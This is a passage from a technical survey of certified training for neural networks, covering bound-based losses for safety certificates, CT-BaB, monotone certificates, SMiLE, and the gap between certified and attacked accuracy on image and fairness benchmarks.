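Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, apply a bound-based loss to systems that move partly at random, such as an aircraft in turbulent air. The task is to prove that the system will probably reach a goal region before it enters an unsafe one. The proof takes the form of a function V, called a certificate, that meets four conditions:

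- V is at least 0 everywhere in the domain.
- V is at most 1 wherever the system can start.
- V is at least β in the unsafe region.
- Outside the goal and unsafe regions, V decreases on average as the system moves.

The system then reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% for β = 20. This is because V starts at 1 or below and falls on average. If the system had more than a 5% chance of reaching a place where V is at least 20, the average of V would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1.

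V is itself a neural network. The fourth condition involves V's second derivatives, and a ReLU has no derivative at its corner, so Kong and colleagues use smooth sigmoid units. They write the average rate of change of V as a larger network, G, that shares V's weights. They then propagate interval bounds through G in the same way as through V.

The loss adds up the certified violations of all four conditions. Writing "low" and "high" for the certified bounds on a cell q, it is

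> sum over all cells: ReLU(0 − V_low(q))
>
> + sum over cells that touch the starting region: ReLU(V_high(q) − 1)
>
> + sum over cells that touch the unsafe region: ReLU(β − V_low(q))
>
> + sum over cells that touch the region where V must decrease: ReLU(G_high(q) + ε_gen)

The small constant ε_gen is there because the fourth condition requires G to be strictly below 0. Without the constant, the loss could be zero when G is exactly 0.

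Suppose β = 20 and the certified lower bound on V over a cell in the unsafe region is 18.5. The cell adds 1.5 to the loss, whether or not V falls below 20 there. If the program splits the cell and the halves have lower bounds of 20.3 and 19.6, together they add only 0.4.

This loss has no term for prediction accuracy, because V has no training data to fit and only has to satisfy the four conditions. SMiLE has the harder task of satisfying a rule while still predicting well.

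### Two theorems and the need for a margin

Kong and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, V is a valid certificate. The proof takes one line, since a sum of ReLU terms is zero only when every certified bound satisfies its condition.

They also prove a partial converse. If a network satisfies all four conditions strictly, its loss becomes zero once the cells are small enough. On a closed and bounded domain, such a network satisfies the conditions by at least some positive margin. The error in the bounds decreases as the cells shrink, and it falls below that margin at some finite cell size. The proof also requires ε_gen to be less than half the margin.

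Large cells can make a loss of zero impossible, even for a perfect certificate. If one cell touches both the starting region and the unsafe region, the loss requires V to be both at most 1 and at least 20 throughout the cell, so that cell adds at least 19 to the loss whatever the weights are.

The two-neuron network f from the branch-and-bound example shows why the margin matters. Its output is exactly 1 on the interval from 1 to 2. If we split that interval into N equal cells, interval bounds prove only that f ≤ 1 + 1/N on each cell. The table shows the sum of the violation bounds for three versions of the rule.

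| Cells on [1, 2] | f ≤ 0.8 (false) | f ≤ 1 (true, no margin) | f ≤ 1.1 (true, margin 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 21 | 1 | 0 |

With a margin of 0.1, ten cells are enough to bring the loss to zero. Without a margin, the loss stays at 1 however many cells are used, because it sums N bounds that each shrink as 1/N. The certified bound U is the largest of these bounds, not their sum. For the false rule, the sum grows even as U falls from 1.2 to 0.21. A loss that sums the cells' bounds is therefore a poor measure of the worst case until it reaches zero.

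The converse also assumes that the right weights are already in place, and doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. If training reaches its computing limit before finding them, the algorithm returns "UNSAT". Solvers normally use this word to mean that no solution exists, but here it means only that training didn't find one.

### Splitting and merging cells

Halving every side of every cell would multiply the number of cells by 2 in one dimension and by 32 in five. Kong and colleagues therefore keep a separate set of cells for each condition, and periodically split only the cells with the largest violations. They also merge neighbouring cells that satisfy their condition by at least a chosen margin. Few cells qualify if this margin is too large, but if it is too small, the program merges cells that barely passed, and the looser bound on the merged cell makes the loss jump back up.

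Training on the certified bound starts from a network pretrained by ordinary methods, for example on sampled points. The target probability can also start low and increase in steps.

The comparison method, by Neustroev and colleagues, trains V first and only then divides the domain into cells to check it. The target probability was 95% in every case. The systems in the table are a pendulum and geometric Brownian motion, a family of test systems that can have any number of dimensions.

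| System | Check after training: time | Check after training: cells | Bound-based loss: time | Bound-based loss: cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2D | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Brownian, 2D | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
| Brownian, 3D | out of memory | 434,186 | 640 s | 7,319 |
| Brownian, 4D | not run | not run | 1.2 hours | 61,228 |
| Brownian, 5D | not run | not run | 31.7 hours | 342,208 |

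Training on the bound reduced the number of cells by a factor of 5 on the pendulum and about 150 on the 2D Brownian system. It wasn't always faster, and on the pendulum it took more than three times as long. The five-dimensional case took over a day even though V had only 80 hidden neurons. For ten dimensions, the team switched to random sampling, which can leave a small region of violations.

The same loss can train a controller together with its certificate, because G also depends on the controller's weights. If a controller makes V hard to certify, the gradient pushes its weights towards a controller that is easier to certify. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems in two or three dimensions, all with a target of 95%. The hardest, a NASA tiltrotor aircraft called the XV-15 that has to move from near-hover to forward flight, took 22.8 hours and 167,411 cells. In simulation, all four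 controllers reached their goals in every run, so the certified 95% may be well below the true probability.

### Why counterexample training leaves the bounds loose

A network can obey a rule everywhere and still be very hard to verify. Compare two networks on inputs from 0 to 1:

> A(x) = ReLU(x)
>
> B(x) = 11 · ReLU(x) − 10 · ReLU(x)

A and B both return x, so both satisfy the rule that the output is at most 1.2. Interval bounds prove this for A without splitting the input range. For B, they combine the largest value of the first term with the smallest value of the second, which gives an upper limit of 11. Proving the rule for B requires splitting the input range into 50 equal cells.

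A search for counterexamples finds none in either network, so training on counterexamples provides no signal for turning B into A. A bound-based loss, computed on a single cell, is 0 for A and 9.8 for B.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* about controllers that should bring a system to rest. They add that counterexample training usually needs a specially designed starting point. Their method, CT-BaB, trains on certified bounds and splits the domain during training.

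### CT-BaB and its certified region

A Lyapunov function V proves that a controlled system settles to a rest state. Like a measure of energy, V is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every time step. CT-BaB requires each step to reduce V by at least a fraction κ wherever V is below a threshold ρ, and to keep the system inside a given box. The system then settles from every starting state with V below ρ. These states form the certified region, which should be as large as possible.

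For a state x and the state x⁺ that follows it, the violation is

> g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ) · V(x)) + distance outside the box)

The distance outside the box is the amount by which x⁺ leaves it, summed over the dimensions. The minimum limits the rule to the certified region, because outside that region ρ − V(x) is zero or negative, so g can't be positive.

The loss averages ReLU(ḡ(q) + ε) over all cells, where ḡ(q) is the certified upper bound on g in cell q and ε is 0.0001. A second term gives a small weight to the worst violation that an attack finds in each cell, which removes most real counterexamples early. A third term penalises a certified region that contains too few random sample points. Without it, training could make V large everywhere and satisfy the rule with an almost empty region.

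As printed, this loss can't reach zero, because neither entry in the minimum is negative inside the certified region. So g is at least 0 there, and every cell that overlaps the region adds at least ε to the loss. Shi and colleagues instead measure progress by the share of cells with ḡ(q) ≤ 0.

The rule also has no margin at the rest state, where V is 0 both before and after a step. So the strictness that Kong and colleagues assume in their converse theorem is missing there, and splitting might never finish. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance, set to one millionth in their example.

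CT-BaB uses the bound as a training loss, starting with tens of thousands of cells. After each pass through them, it cuts every unproved cell in half along the dimension that gives the lowest loss. For a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, the number of cells grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. When training ended, 95.6% of them had a bound of zero or below, and the lowest share for any system was 94.0%. The certificate came from a separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, which split the remaining cells further until it had proved the property for all of them.

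The table compares it with the previous best method, which trained on counterexamples. It gives the certified region as a share of the box, calculated from the volumes Shi and colleagues report. "Sensors only" means the controller must estimate the state from sensor readings, which adds the estimation errors as dimensions.

| System | Dimensions | Counterexamples: verification | Counterexamples: region | CT-BaB: verification | CT-BaB: region |
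|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 42% | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path tracking | 2 | 39 s | 51% | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Pendulum, sensors only | 4 | 94 s | 27% | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, sensors only | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.0007% | 0.8 hours | 0.11% |

CT-BaB certifies a larger region in less time on every system. On the largest system, the region is 164 times as big, but it still covers only about a thousandth of the box.

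Part of the speed-up in the table comes from starting α,β-CROWN with the cells that training has already split. If it starts from the whole box instead, verifying the six-dimensional quadrotor takes 144 seconds, which is still about 27 times faster than the counterexample method. That gain must come from the network, since the verifier doesn't use the training cells. On the eight-dimensional quadrotor, verification from the whole box didn't finish within 12 hours.

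Training alone took less time with CT-BaB on the ordinary pendulum and path tracking, but longer on the other three systems. Including training, the six-dimensional quadrotor took 1.5 hours with CT-BaB and 1.2 hours with counterexamples, while the eight-dimensional one took 2.8 hours with CT-BaB and 9 hours with counterexamples. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CT-BaB, report a smaller speedup for the 2D quadrotor, with verification five times faster, but they don't say which version they compared.

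### When a few points are enough

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) also proves that a loss of zero certifies safety, but its loss contains no certified bounds and uses only the corners of cells. This works because the paper assumes the system is monotone, meaning that a higher state or input never leads to a lower next state. In a traffic model, for example, more cars on one stretch of road now never lead to fewer cars on any stretch a moment later.

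Their certificate is a network B that is low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. They build B so that it can never decrease when a state variable increases, mainly by using weights that are zero or positive. In the simplest version, with thresholds γ < δ < η, the loss is zero if

- B is at most γ at the upper corner of every cell that covers the starting region,
- B is at least η at the lower corner of every cell that covers the unsafe region, and
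- whenever B is at most δ at a cell's lower corner, B is at most δ one step after the cell's upper corner.

If a state x in a cell has B(x) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ at the cell's lower corner, because that corner is no higher than x in any variable. The third condition then ensures that B is at most δ one step after the upper corner. Because the system is monotone, a step from x can't lead to a higher state than a step from the upper corner, so B is at most δ after the step from x too. The system therefore never moves from a state where B is at most δ to the unsafe region, where B is at least η.

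So a loss on finitely many points can prove a property over a continuous domain if something else, here monotonicity, guarantees what happens between the points. The spike network's output rises and then falls, so it isn't monotonic, and checking only the ends of each cell would miss the spike.

B is monotone by design, but Alavi and colleagues have to assume that the system is monotone too. They treat it as a black box that they can only query through a simulator, and no finite number of queries can prove that it is monotone. They base the assumption on prior knowledge, such as the physics of the system, and zero loss proves nothing if that knowledge is wrong.

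The method certified a power-grid model with 13,659 state variables in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 simulator queries. However, it still needs cells. In a two-dimensional traffic example with the one-step conditions above, the program failed with four cells and succeeded only after they were split into 103,000. Checking several steps ahead at once can reduce the number of cells needed.

### How SMiLE compares

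SMiLE is closer to a bound-based loss than its use of counterexamples suggests. If its generator finds the worst counterexample that the boxes around the embeddings allow, the violation of that counterexample equals the tightest certified bound the boxes can give. If no other counterexample is equally bad, the violation and the bound also have the same gradient with respect to the weights, so a gradient step on the violation is also a gradient step on the bound.

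To save time, the 2026 version trains on the first counterexample it finds instead of the worst, so the loss no longer matches the bound and can be far below it. A violation of zero on one counterexample proves nothing until the solver searches again. A loss over cells covers every unproved part of the domain at each step, but the program has to store and bound all those parts.

| Method | What training differentiates | What the proof splits | Largest case |
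|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Bounds on all cells | Input domain | 5 inputs |
| CT-BaB | Bounds on all cells, plus attack points | Input domain | 8 inputs |
| Alavi and colleagues | Values at cell corners | Input domain | 13,659 inputs, monotone systems only |
| SMiLE | One counterexample at a time | Modes of small auxiliary models | 784 inputs, linear auxiliary models |

Dividing the input space into cells is impractical for SMiLE's digit task, because halving the range of each of the 784 pixels just once would give 2^784 cells. SMiLE's solver doesn't need a grid, but its search slows down as the auxiliary models gain neurons.

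Kong and colleagues and the CT-BaB team have tested their losses only on trace properties. A relational property would add dimensions, because each cell would have to contain pairs of inputs. Robustness, or monotonicity in all features, would double the number of dimensions, so a method that can handle eight dimensions could check these properties only for networks with up to four input features. Fairness would add only one dimension, because the two applicants differ only in the protected feature, but the smallest of SMiLE's fairness datasets has 12 input features and would therefore need 13 dimensions.

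## How far apart are certified and empirical satisfaction?

A network with a certified bound of U = 0 passes every possible test, so its found violation L is 0 too. When U is positive, there is usually a gap between L and U, with the worst-case violation V* somewhere inside it. The gap has up to three parts. To separate them, we need one more number, A, the largest violation that the overapproximation allows, false counterexamples included:

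> L ≤ V* ≤ A ≤ U
>
> U − L = (V* − L) + (A − V*) + (U − A)

| Part of the gap | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| V* − L | The tests missed the worst case | More tests or a stronger attack |
| A − V* | The overapproximation contains outputs that the network can't produce | A tighter relaxation, or retraining the network to suit the current one |
| U − A | The solver stopped before it finished | More solver time |

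Suppose tests find a violation of 0.05 (L), the true worst case is 0.12, the boxes in a SMiLE network allow violations up to 0.30, and the solver has proved an upper bound of only 0.45 (U) when its time runs out. The gap between L and U is 0.40, of which 0.07 comes from the tests, 0.18 from the overapproximation and 0.15 from the solver. More solver time can lower U to 0.30 at best, while more testing can only raise L, to at most 0.12.

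Developers know L and U but rarely the two numbers between them. If the solver runs to the end, U equals A. Developers can then run the whole network on the worst counterexample the solver returned. If the real violation is as large as A, all four numbers are equal. If it is smaller, the remaining gap could come from the tests, the overapproximation or both.

How the excess divides between overapproximation and incomplete search also depends on the verifier. For the spike network from the earlier sections, a linear program gives an upper bound of 4.998, while the true maximum is 0.1. If the verifier stops there, the whole excess comes from the overapproximation. In branch and bound, the same excess comes from incomplete search, because one split removes it. An exact search has A = V*, so enough solver time always brings U down to V*. SMiLE's search can't do this because it doesn't analyze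 the backbone's internals.

### The digit experiment

Francobaldi and colleagues measured certified and empirical satisfaction on networks that decide whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is a zero. For each of five values of δ, the largest change allowed in any pixel, they trained three SMiLE networks with different output limits ε. They compared these networks with an ordinary network and with CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al., 2020), which trains on a mix of the ordinary loss and a certified worst-case loss around each training image. To bound the worst-case loss, CROWN-IBP passes intervals through the hidden layers, then uses tighter linear bounds for the output.

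The table gives three accuracies, in per cent, on the first 1,000 test images. SMiLE's are averages over its three networks. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which here changes the image, not the weights. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error and then brings them back within δ. Verified accuracy is the share for which the prediction is correct and a proof shows that no allowed change can flip it.

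| δ | Ordinary: clean / attacked / verified | CROWN-IBP: clean / attacked / verified | SMiLE: clean / attacked / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.6 / 99.5 / 0 | 100.0 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 98.80 / 98.47 / 97.57 |
| 0.025 | 99.6 / 98.4 / 0 | 99.8 / 99.7 / 99.6 | 98.60 / 97.90 / 96.37 |
| 0.050 | 99.6 / 90.4 / 0 | 99.7 / 99.4 / 99.2 | 97.87 / 96.07 / 94.33 |
| 0.075 | 99.6 / 75.7 / 0 | 99.6 / 99.2 / 99.2 | 97.07 / 94.20 / 92.37 |
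| 0.100 | 99.6 / 66.8 / 0 | 99.6 / 99.3 / 99.0 | 95.87 / 92.17 / 90.57 |

Because accuracy counts successes rather than violations, verified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of robust, correct predictions, and attacked accuracy is an upper bound. At δ = 0.1, this share is between 90.57% and 92.17% for SMiLE, between 99.0% and 99.3% for CROWN-IBP, and between 0% and 66.8% for the ordinary network.

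The ordinary network's verified accuracy is 0 by definition. Francobaldi's thesis explains that no image counts as verified for a network without its own certification mechanism, so the 0 isn't evidence that a verifier failed. At δ = 0.01, where PGD attacks almost never succeed, a good verifier might certify many of the images.

CROWN-IBP is more accurate than SMiLE on every measure. SMiLE's verified accuracy at δ = 0.1 is also about the same as that of a network that always answers "not zero". Such a network is right about 90% of the time, because only about a tenth of MNIST digits are zeros. If its constant logit is below −ε, it satisfies the robustness rule perfectly, and all three of its accuracies are about 90%. SMiLE's clean accuracy shows that it recognises many zeros, but most of the images it certifies may be other digits. Francobaldi and colleagues don't report verified accuracy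 for zeros separately.

### Zero violation with less than 100% verified accuracy

All 15 SMiLE networks finished with U = 0, yet their verified accuracy is below 100%. The certificate proves only that a change of up to δ in the image never moves the logit by more than ε. It doesn't prove that the network classifies the image correctly, or that the logit is far enough from 0 for the class to stay the same.

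At δ = 0.1, the test images divide as follows, on average:

| Result | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 4.13% |
| Correct at first, but PGD flips the class | 3.70% |
| PGD fails, but there is no proof | 1.60% |
| Correct and verified | 90.57% |

The undecided 1.60% have logits between −ε and ε, so the defence described earlier rejects their predictions. But ε limits how much the logit can change near any image, and it may change much less near a particular one. For example, suppose ε = 1 and an image has a logit of 0.8. If no allowed change to the image moves the logit by more than 0.3, the class can't flip, but the defence still rejects the prediction.

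A smaller ε narrows the rejection zone, but it doesn't necessarily give a better network. The thesis lists the results at δ = 0.1 for each ε:

| ε | Clean | Attacked | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 97.2 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 | 96.0 | 91.9 | 90.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 0.7 |

The undecided share falls from 2.5% to 0.7% because attacked accuracy drops by 1.6 points while verified accuracy barely changes. The drop in attacked accuracy comes from a 2.8-point loss in clean accuracy. PGD flips fewer images at ε = 0.75 (2.9%) than at ε = 1.25 (4.1%).

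SMiLE is less accurate, but its check is very fast because it only compares the logit the network has already computed with ε. Predicting and checking the test images took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for the ordinary network to predict without checking. CROWN-IBP took 11.20 seconds, about 370 times as long as SMiLE, because it computes new bounds around each image. SMiLE also trained faster, taking 7,717 seconds against 14,138.

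The check is fast because SMiLE proves one global limit for all images during training and needs no new proof for each image. CROWN-IBP trains for robustness only around the training images, which is a weaker requirement and leaves more freedom to fit the data. According to the thesis, this difference was expected to reduce SMiLE's accuracy. A developer could run the fast check first and use a slower verifier only on the images that fail it.

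### The fairness experiments

The fairness experiments limit how much a prediction may change when only race changes. Race is a yes-or-no feature in all three datasets. In Compas and Law, it records whether a person is Caucasian, and in Crime, whether non-Caucasians make up more than 6% of a community. For each test record, Francobaldi and colleagues flipped this feature and measured the change in the output. They call the largest such change the counterfactual variation.

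| Dataset | Prediction | Records | Test pairs (30%) | Enforced ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Reoffending within two years | 3,168 | about 950 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Law | Admission to law school | 67,578 | about 20,300 | 1 to 5 |
| Crime | Violent crime rate | 1,198 | about 360 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

The comparison method was CertiFair, which Khedr and Shoukry published in 2023. It also covers the whole input domain during training, and it adds a fairness penalty to the ordinary loss, using a sound but incomplete verifier. The user chooses the weight of the penalty but can't set ε. The thesis classifies CertiFair as heuristic because the trained network has no guarantee.

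Francobaldi and colleagues trained five networks per dataset with each method, and all 15 SMiLE networks reached U = 0. The SMiLE networks have lower counterfactual variation than the ordinary network on all three datasets, and their variation falls as ε falls. SMiLE also predicts better than CertiFair, usually with equal or lower variation. The paper shows these comparisons in plots, without a table of values.

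These plots compare the methods only on the test pairs. SMiLE's certificate also guarantees that no pair in the domain differs by more than ε. For the other two methods, a worse pair may exist outside the test set. If a rival's variation on the test pairs exceeds SMiLE's ε, the results prove that the SMiLE network has a smaller worst case. Otherwise, they don't prove this. Running a verifier on the trained CertiFair networks would give an upper bound for them too.

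For SMiLE, the largest change that race can cause may also be well below ε, and the search might prove a tighter limit. Developers could run the search again on the finished network, without retraining, with ε set to 0. The violation would then equal the output change, so the resulting U would be a certified limit on that change, which they could compare directly with the test result.

How useful a guarantee is depends on ε. On Compas, the strictest rule limits the effect of race on the predicted risk to about five percentage points. On Law, the loosest rule would still allow race to turn a very likely rejection into a very likely admission.

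### Certified and attacked accuracy on standard image benchmarks

Research on the gap between testing and proof has focused on the local robustness of image classifiers. The usual benchmarks are MNIST with all ten digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (more classes). Researchers certify each test image separately.

Results are hard to compare across papers because teams use different verifiers and time limits and often tune their rivals' methods poorly. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) therefore trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each of the leading methods and tuned each method carefully. It verified every network by branch and bound, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with δ = 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps.

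| Training method | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 0.17 |
| Intervals on a small box (SABR) | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| Attacks and intervals (MTL-IBP) | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |

Adversarial training attacks each training image and then trains the network on the result. It produces the network that best withstands attacks, but that network's robustness can be proved for almost no images. Interval training nearly eliminates the gap between certified and empirical accuracy, but its clean accuracy is more than 20 points lower than that of adversarial training. SABR and MTL-IBP have wider gaps than interval training but higher certified accuracy.

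MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of two losses:

> (1 − α) · loss on the attacked image + α · loss on the interval bounds

The first loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the second is an upper bound. Their average may be below the true worst case, so it isn't a certificate. Training doesn't need one, because a separate verifier supplies the proof afterward. SABR gets a similar effect by computing interval bounds on a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole range of allowed changes.

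The best results since then come from distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from another (the teacher). *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) starts with a teacher trained on attacked images. The student copies the teacher's internal features while also training on interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) has the student copy the teacher's output probabilities instead. On all five benchmarks, this student reached the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in the paper's comparison. The table compares this student with its teacher, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

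| Benchmark | δ | Teacher: clean | Teacher: attacked | Student: clean | Student: attacked | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

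On CIFAR-10 with δ = 2/255, the student's certified accuracy is 7.3 points below the teacher's attacked accuracy. The student withstands fewer attacks, which accounts for 4.0 points, and the other 3.3 are images on which neither the attack nor the proof succeeds. On MNIST with δ = 0.3, the student's certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's attacked accuracy. The largest drop is in clean accuracy at δ = 8/255, where the student loses almost 20 points. Teacher and student have the same architecture, so the table isolates the effect of training. It doesn't show the best attacked accuracy any network has reached.

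On ImageNet64, a harder benchmark made from downscaled photographs, De Palma certified 14.1% of images at δ = 1/255. The network still classified 18.4% correctly under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 28.6%.

The ranking of the latest methods is uncertain. Melis and colleagues improved on the best earlier ReLU result by an average of 0.37 points over the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet tests. De Palma repeated each experiment six times and found 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 0.5 points on either side of the mean certified accuracy, so a lead of this size may be partly due to chance. Melis and colleagues also compared their method with De Palma's using the same teacher. Their method certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images at δ = 2/255, and De Palma's certified 59.80%. But they used the settings chosen for their own method, and De Palma's published result is 64.60%. They acknowledge that more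 tuning could narrow the difference.

Tuning has had a large effect before. Mao and colleagues found that plain interval training, properly tuned, certified 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images at δ = 2/255, compared with 52.85% in earlier papers. On MNIST at δ = 0.3, the best newer method in published results appeared to leave about 8% fewer images uncertified than interval training. After fair tuning, it left about 2.5% fewer.

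SortNet holds the overall record at δ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It certifies 40.39% of images with a clean accuracy of 54.84%, beating the best ReLU network on both measures. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so its outputs can never change by more than its inputs do. This makes the certificate a simple check on the distance between the class scores, much like SMiLE's check on the logit. SortNet is well behind at smaller δ, with 56.94% at 2/255 against 65.08%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at large δ.

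Larger Lipschitz networks don't always have better guarantees. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that, with extra training data, making the networks even larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Tighter relaxations reduce the part of the gap that lies between V* and A, but using them during training often doesn't help. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) examines why. On a network with ordinary training, tighter methods such as CROWN and DeepZ certify more images than intervals do. But when each method also supplies the training loss, the network trained with intervals often has the highest certified accuracy.

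Earlier researchers had suggested that tight relaxations restrict the network too much or create hard optimisation problems. Jovanović and colleagues, and separately Lee and colleagues, traced the problem to the shape of the loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) summarises their explanation under three headings:

- Discontinuity: a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump.
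- Non-smoothness: the slope of the loss can change abruptly.
- Sensitivity: the loss goes up and down a lot over short distances, which suggests many local minima where training can get stuck.

We can see a jump in the two-neuron network from the branch-and-bound example if we let its threshold c vary:

> f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c), for x from 0 to 2

The true maximum is c. Bounding f from above with a linear method requires a straight line below the second ReLU. A common rule is to use a line of slope 1 if the neuron's input range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise.

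| Threshold c | True maximum | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 2 | 2 |

The linear bound is never worse than the interval bound, but it doubles when c moves from 0.99 to 1.01, while the interval bound doesn't change. This is a problem for gradient descent, which relies on small steps having small, predictable effects, because the gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump. The jump doesn't matter for verification, where the weights are fixed and any valid bound is acceptable.

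Interval training also changes the network's weights so that interval bounds, which start out loose, become tighter. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness, the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds, both computed on a local linear approximation of the network. A value near 1 means that the interval bounds are almost exact. Earlier work showed that interval training raises this value and that training on other relaxations does not.

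This adjustment strongly restricts the weights, and too much of it is harmful. At small δ, Mao and colleagues found that certified accuracy rose steadily as propagation tightness fell, and the best networks had tightness close to 0. At large δ, they found no clear pattern. These results help explain the success of MTL-IBP and SABR, which use enough of the interval loss to make proofs possible but restrict the weights less than interval training does.

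*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* proposes smoothing the loss so that training can use tight relaxations. It also notes that the leading methods already tighten their interval losses by giving up the guarantee that these losses are upper bounds. This suggests that tighter losses help if they remain easy to minimise. But Mao and colleagues, who cite this work, still found intervals to be the most effective relaxation for training. The best ReLU results from 2026 also combine interval losses with attacks.

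The paradox isn't a universal rule, though. CROWN-IBP is tighter than plain intervals because it uses linear bounds for the output, and it had the higher certified accuracy on three of the five benchmarks in *CTBENCH*:

| Benchmark | δ | IBP: certified | CROWN-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.26 | 98.21 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.80 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.99 | 57.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.28 | 32.59 |
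| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 19.82 | 22.14 |

### Weak proofs and weak attacks

The size of a gap doesn't show whether a weak proof or a weak attack caused it. The most direct way to find out is to run a complete verifier on the undecided cases. If it finds a counterexample, the attack was too weak. If it proves the property, the earlier proof was too weak. If it runs out of time, the case remains undecided.

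The power-grid networks described earlier show both problems. On the 118-bus grid, a completed search found real violations far larger than any in the samples, so the tests were weak. On the 793-bus grid, the huge gap between the largest violation found and the certified bound after ordinary training is probably due to a weak proof.

For image classifiers with interval training, attacks and certified bounds both work well. On MNIST with δ = 0.1, the network in *CTBENCH* has an attacked accuracy of 98.27% and a certified accuracy of 98.26%, so only one of the 10,000 test images is undecided. Such networks have few unstable neurons, which are neurons that switch between active and inactive within the allowed changes to an image. At δ = 0.1, Mao and colleagues estimated that interval training left a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. Having fewer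 of them reduces the number of cases the solver must split. It also makes the loss smoother, which helps attacks find the worst case. In certified training, even a simple one-step attack works about as well as stronger ones.

After adversarial training, the undecided share can exceed 70%, and it is harder to tell whether weak proofs or weak attacks are responsible. Many early defences looked robust only because they were tested with weak attacks, and they failed against attacks designed for them. Networks trained on PGD attacks have held up much better against strong attacks such as AutoAttack. This suggests that much of their undecided share is due to weak proofs, but it doesn't rule out undiscovered counterexamples.

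The certified accuracy of "about 0" for these networks is also a rough estimate, because Mao and colleagues tried to certify only ten images per network and certified none. De Palma tested the first 500 images for each of his teachers, with up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at δ = 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. If the true rate is 17.4%, a random sample of ten images would contain no certifiable image about 15% of the time.

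The first 500 images in a test set may not be representative. On ImageNet64, De Palma's student certified 5.6% of the first 500 images, compared with about 14% of the whole set.

Some images that a verifier can't certify are real failures. On MNIST with δ = 0.1, TAPS, another method that combines attacks and intervals, left 148 of the 10,000 test images uncertified. The network misclassified 142 of them, either unmodified or under attack, so only six were undecided. Certification also tends to fail on the same images across different training methods. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at this δ and found 93 images that couldn't be certified for any of them. If the failures were independent, we would expect almost none. At δ = 0.3, they found 452 such images, which suggests that some digits are difficult for all of these training methods.

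## What can make a reported bound of zero wrong?

SMiLE sets its bound to zero when the solver reports that no counterexample exists. If an error removes solutions from the search, the solver can miss a real violation, and SMiLE then certifies a network that violates the property. An error that adds solutions is less serious because it only makes training remove a violation that doesn't exist. The bound also applies only to the weights and arithmetic that the solver analysed, and the deployed network may differ in both.

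### Solver tolerances

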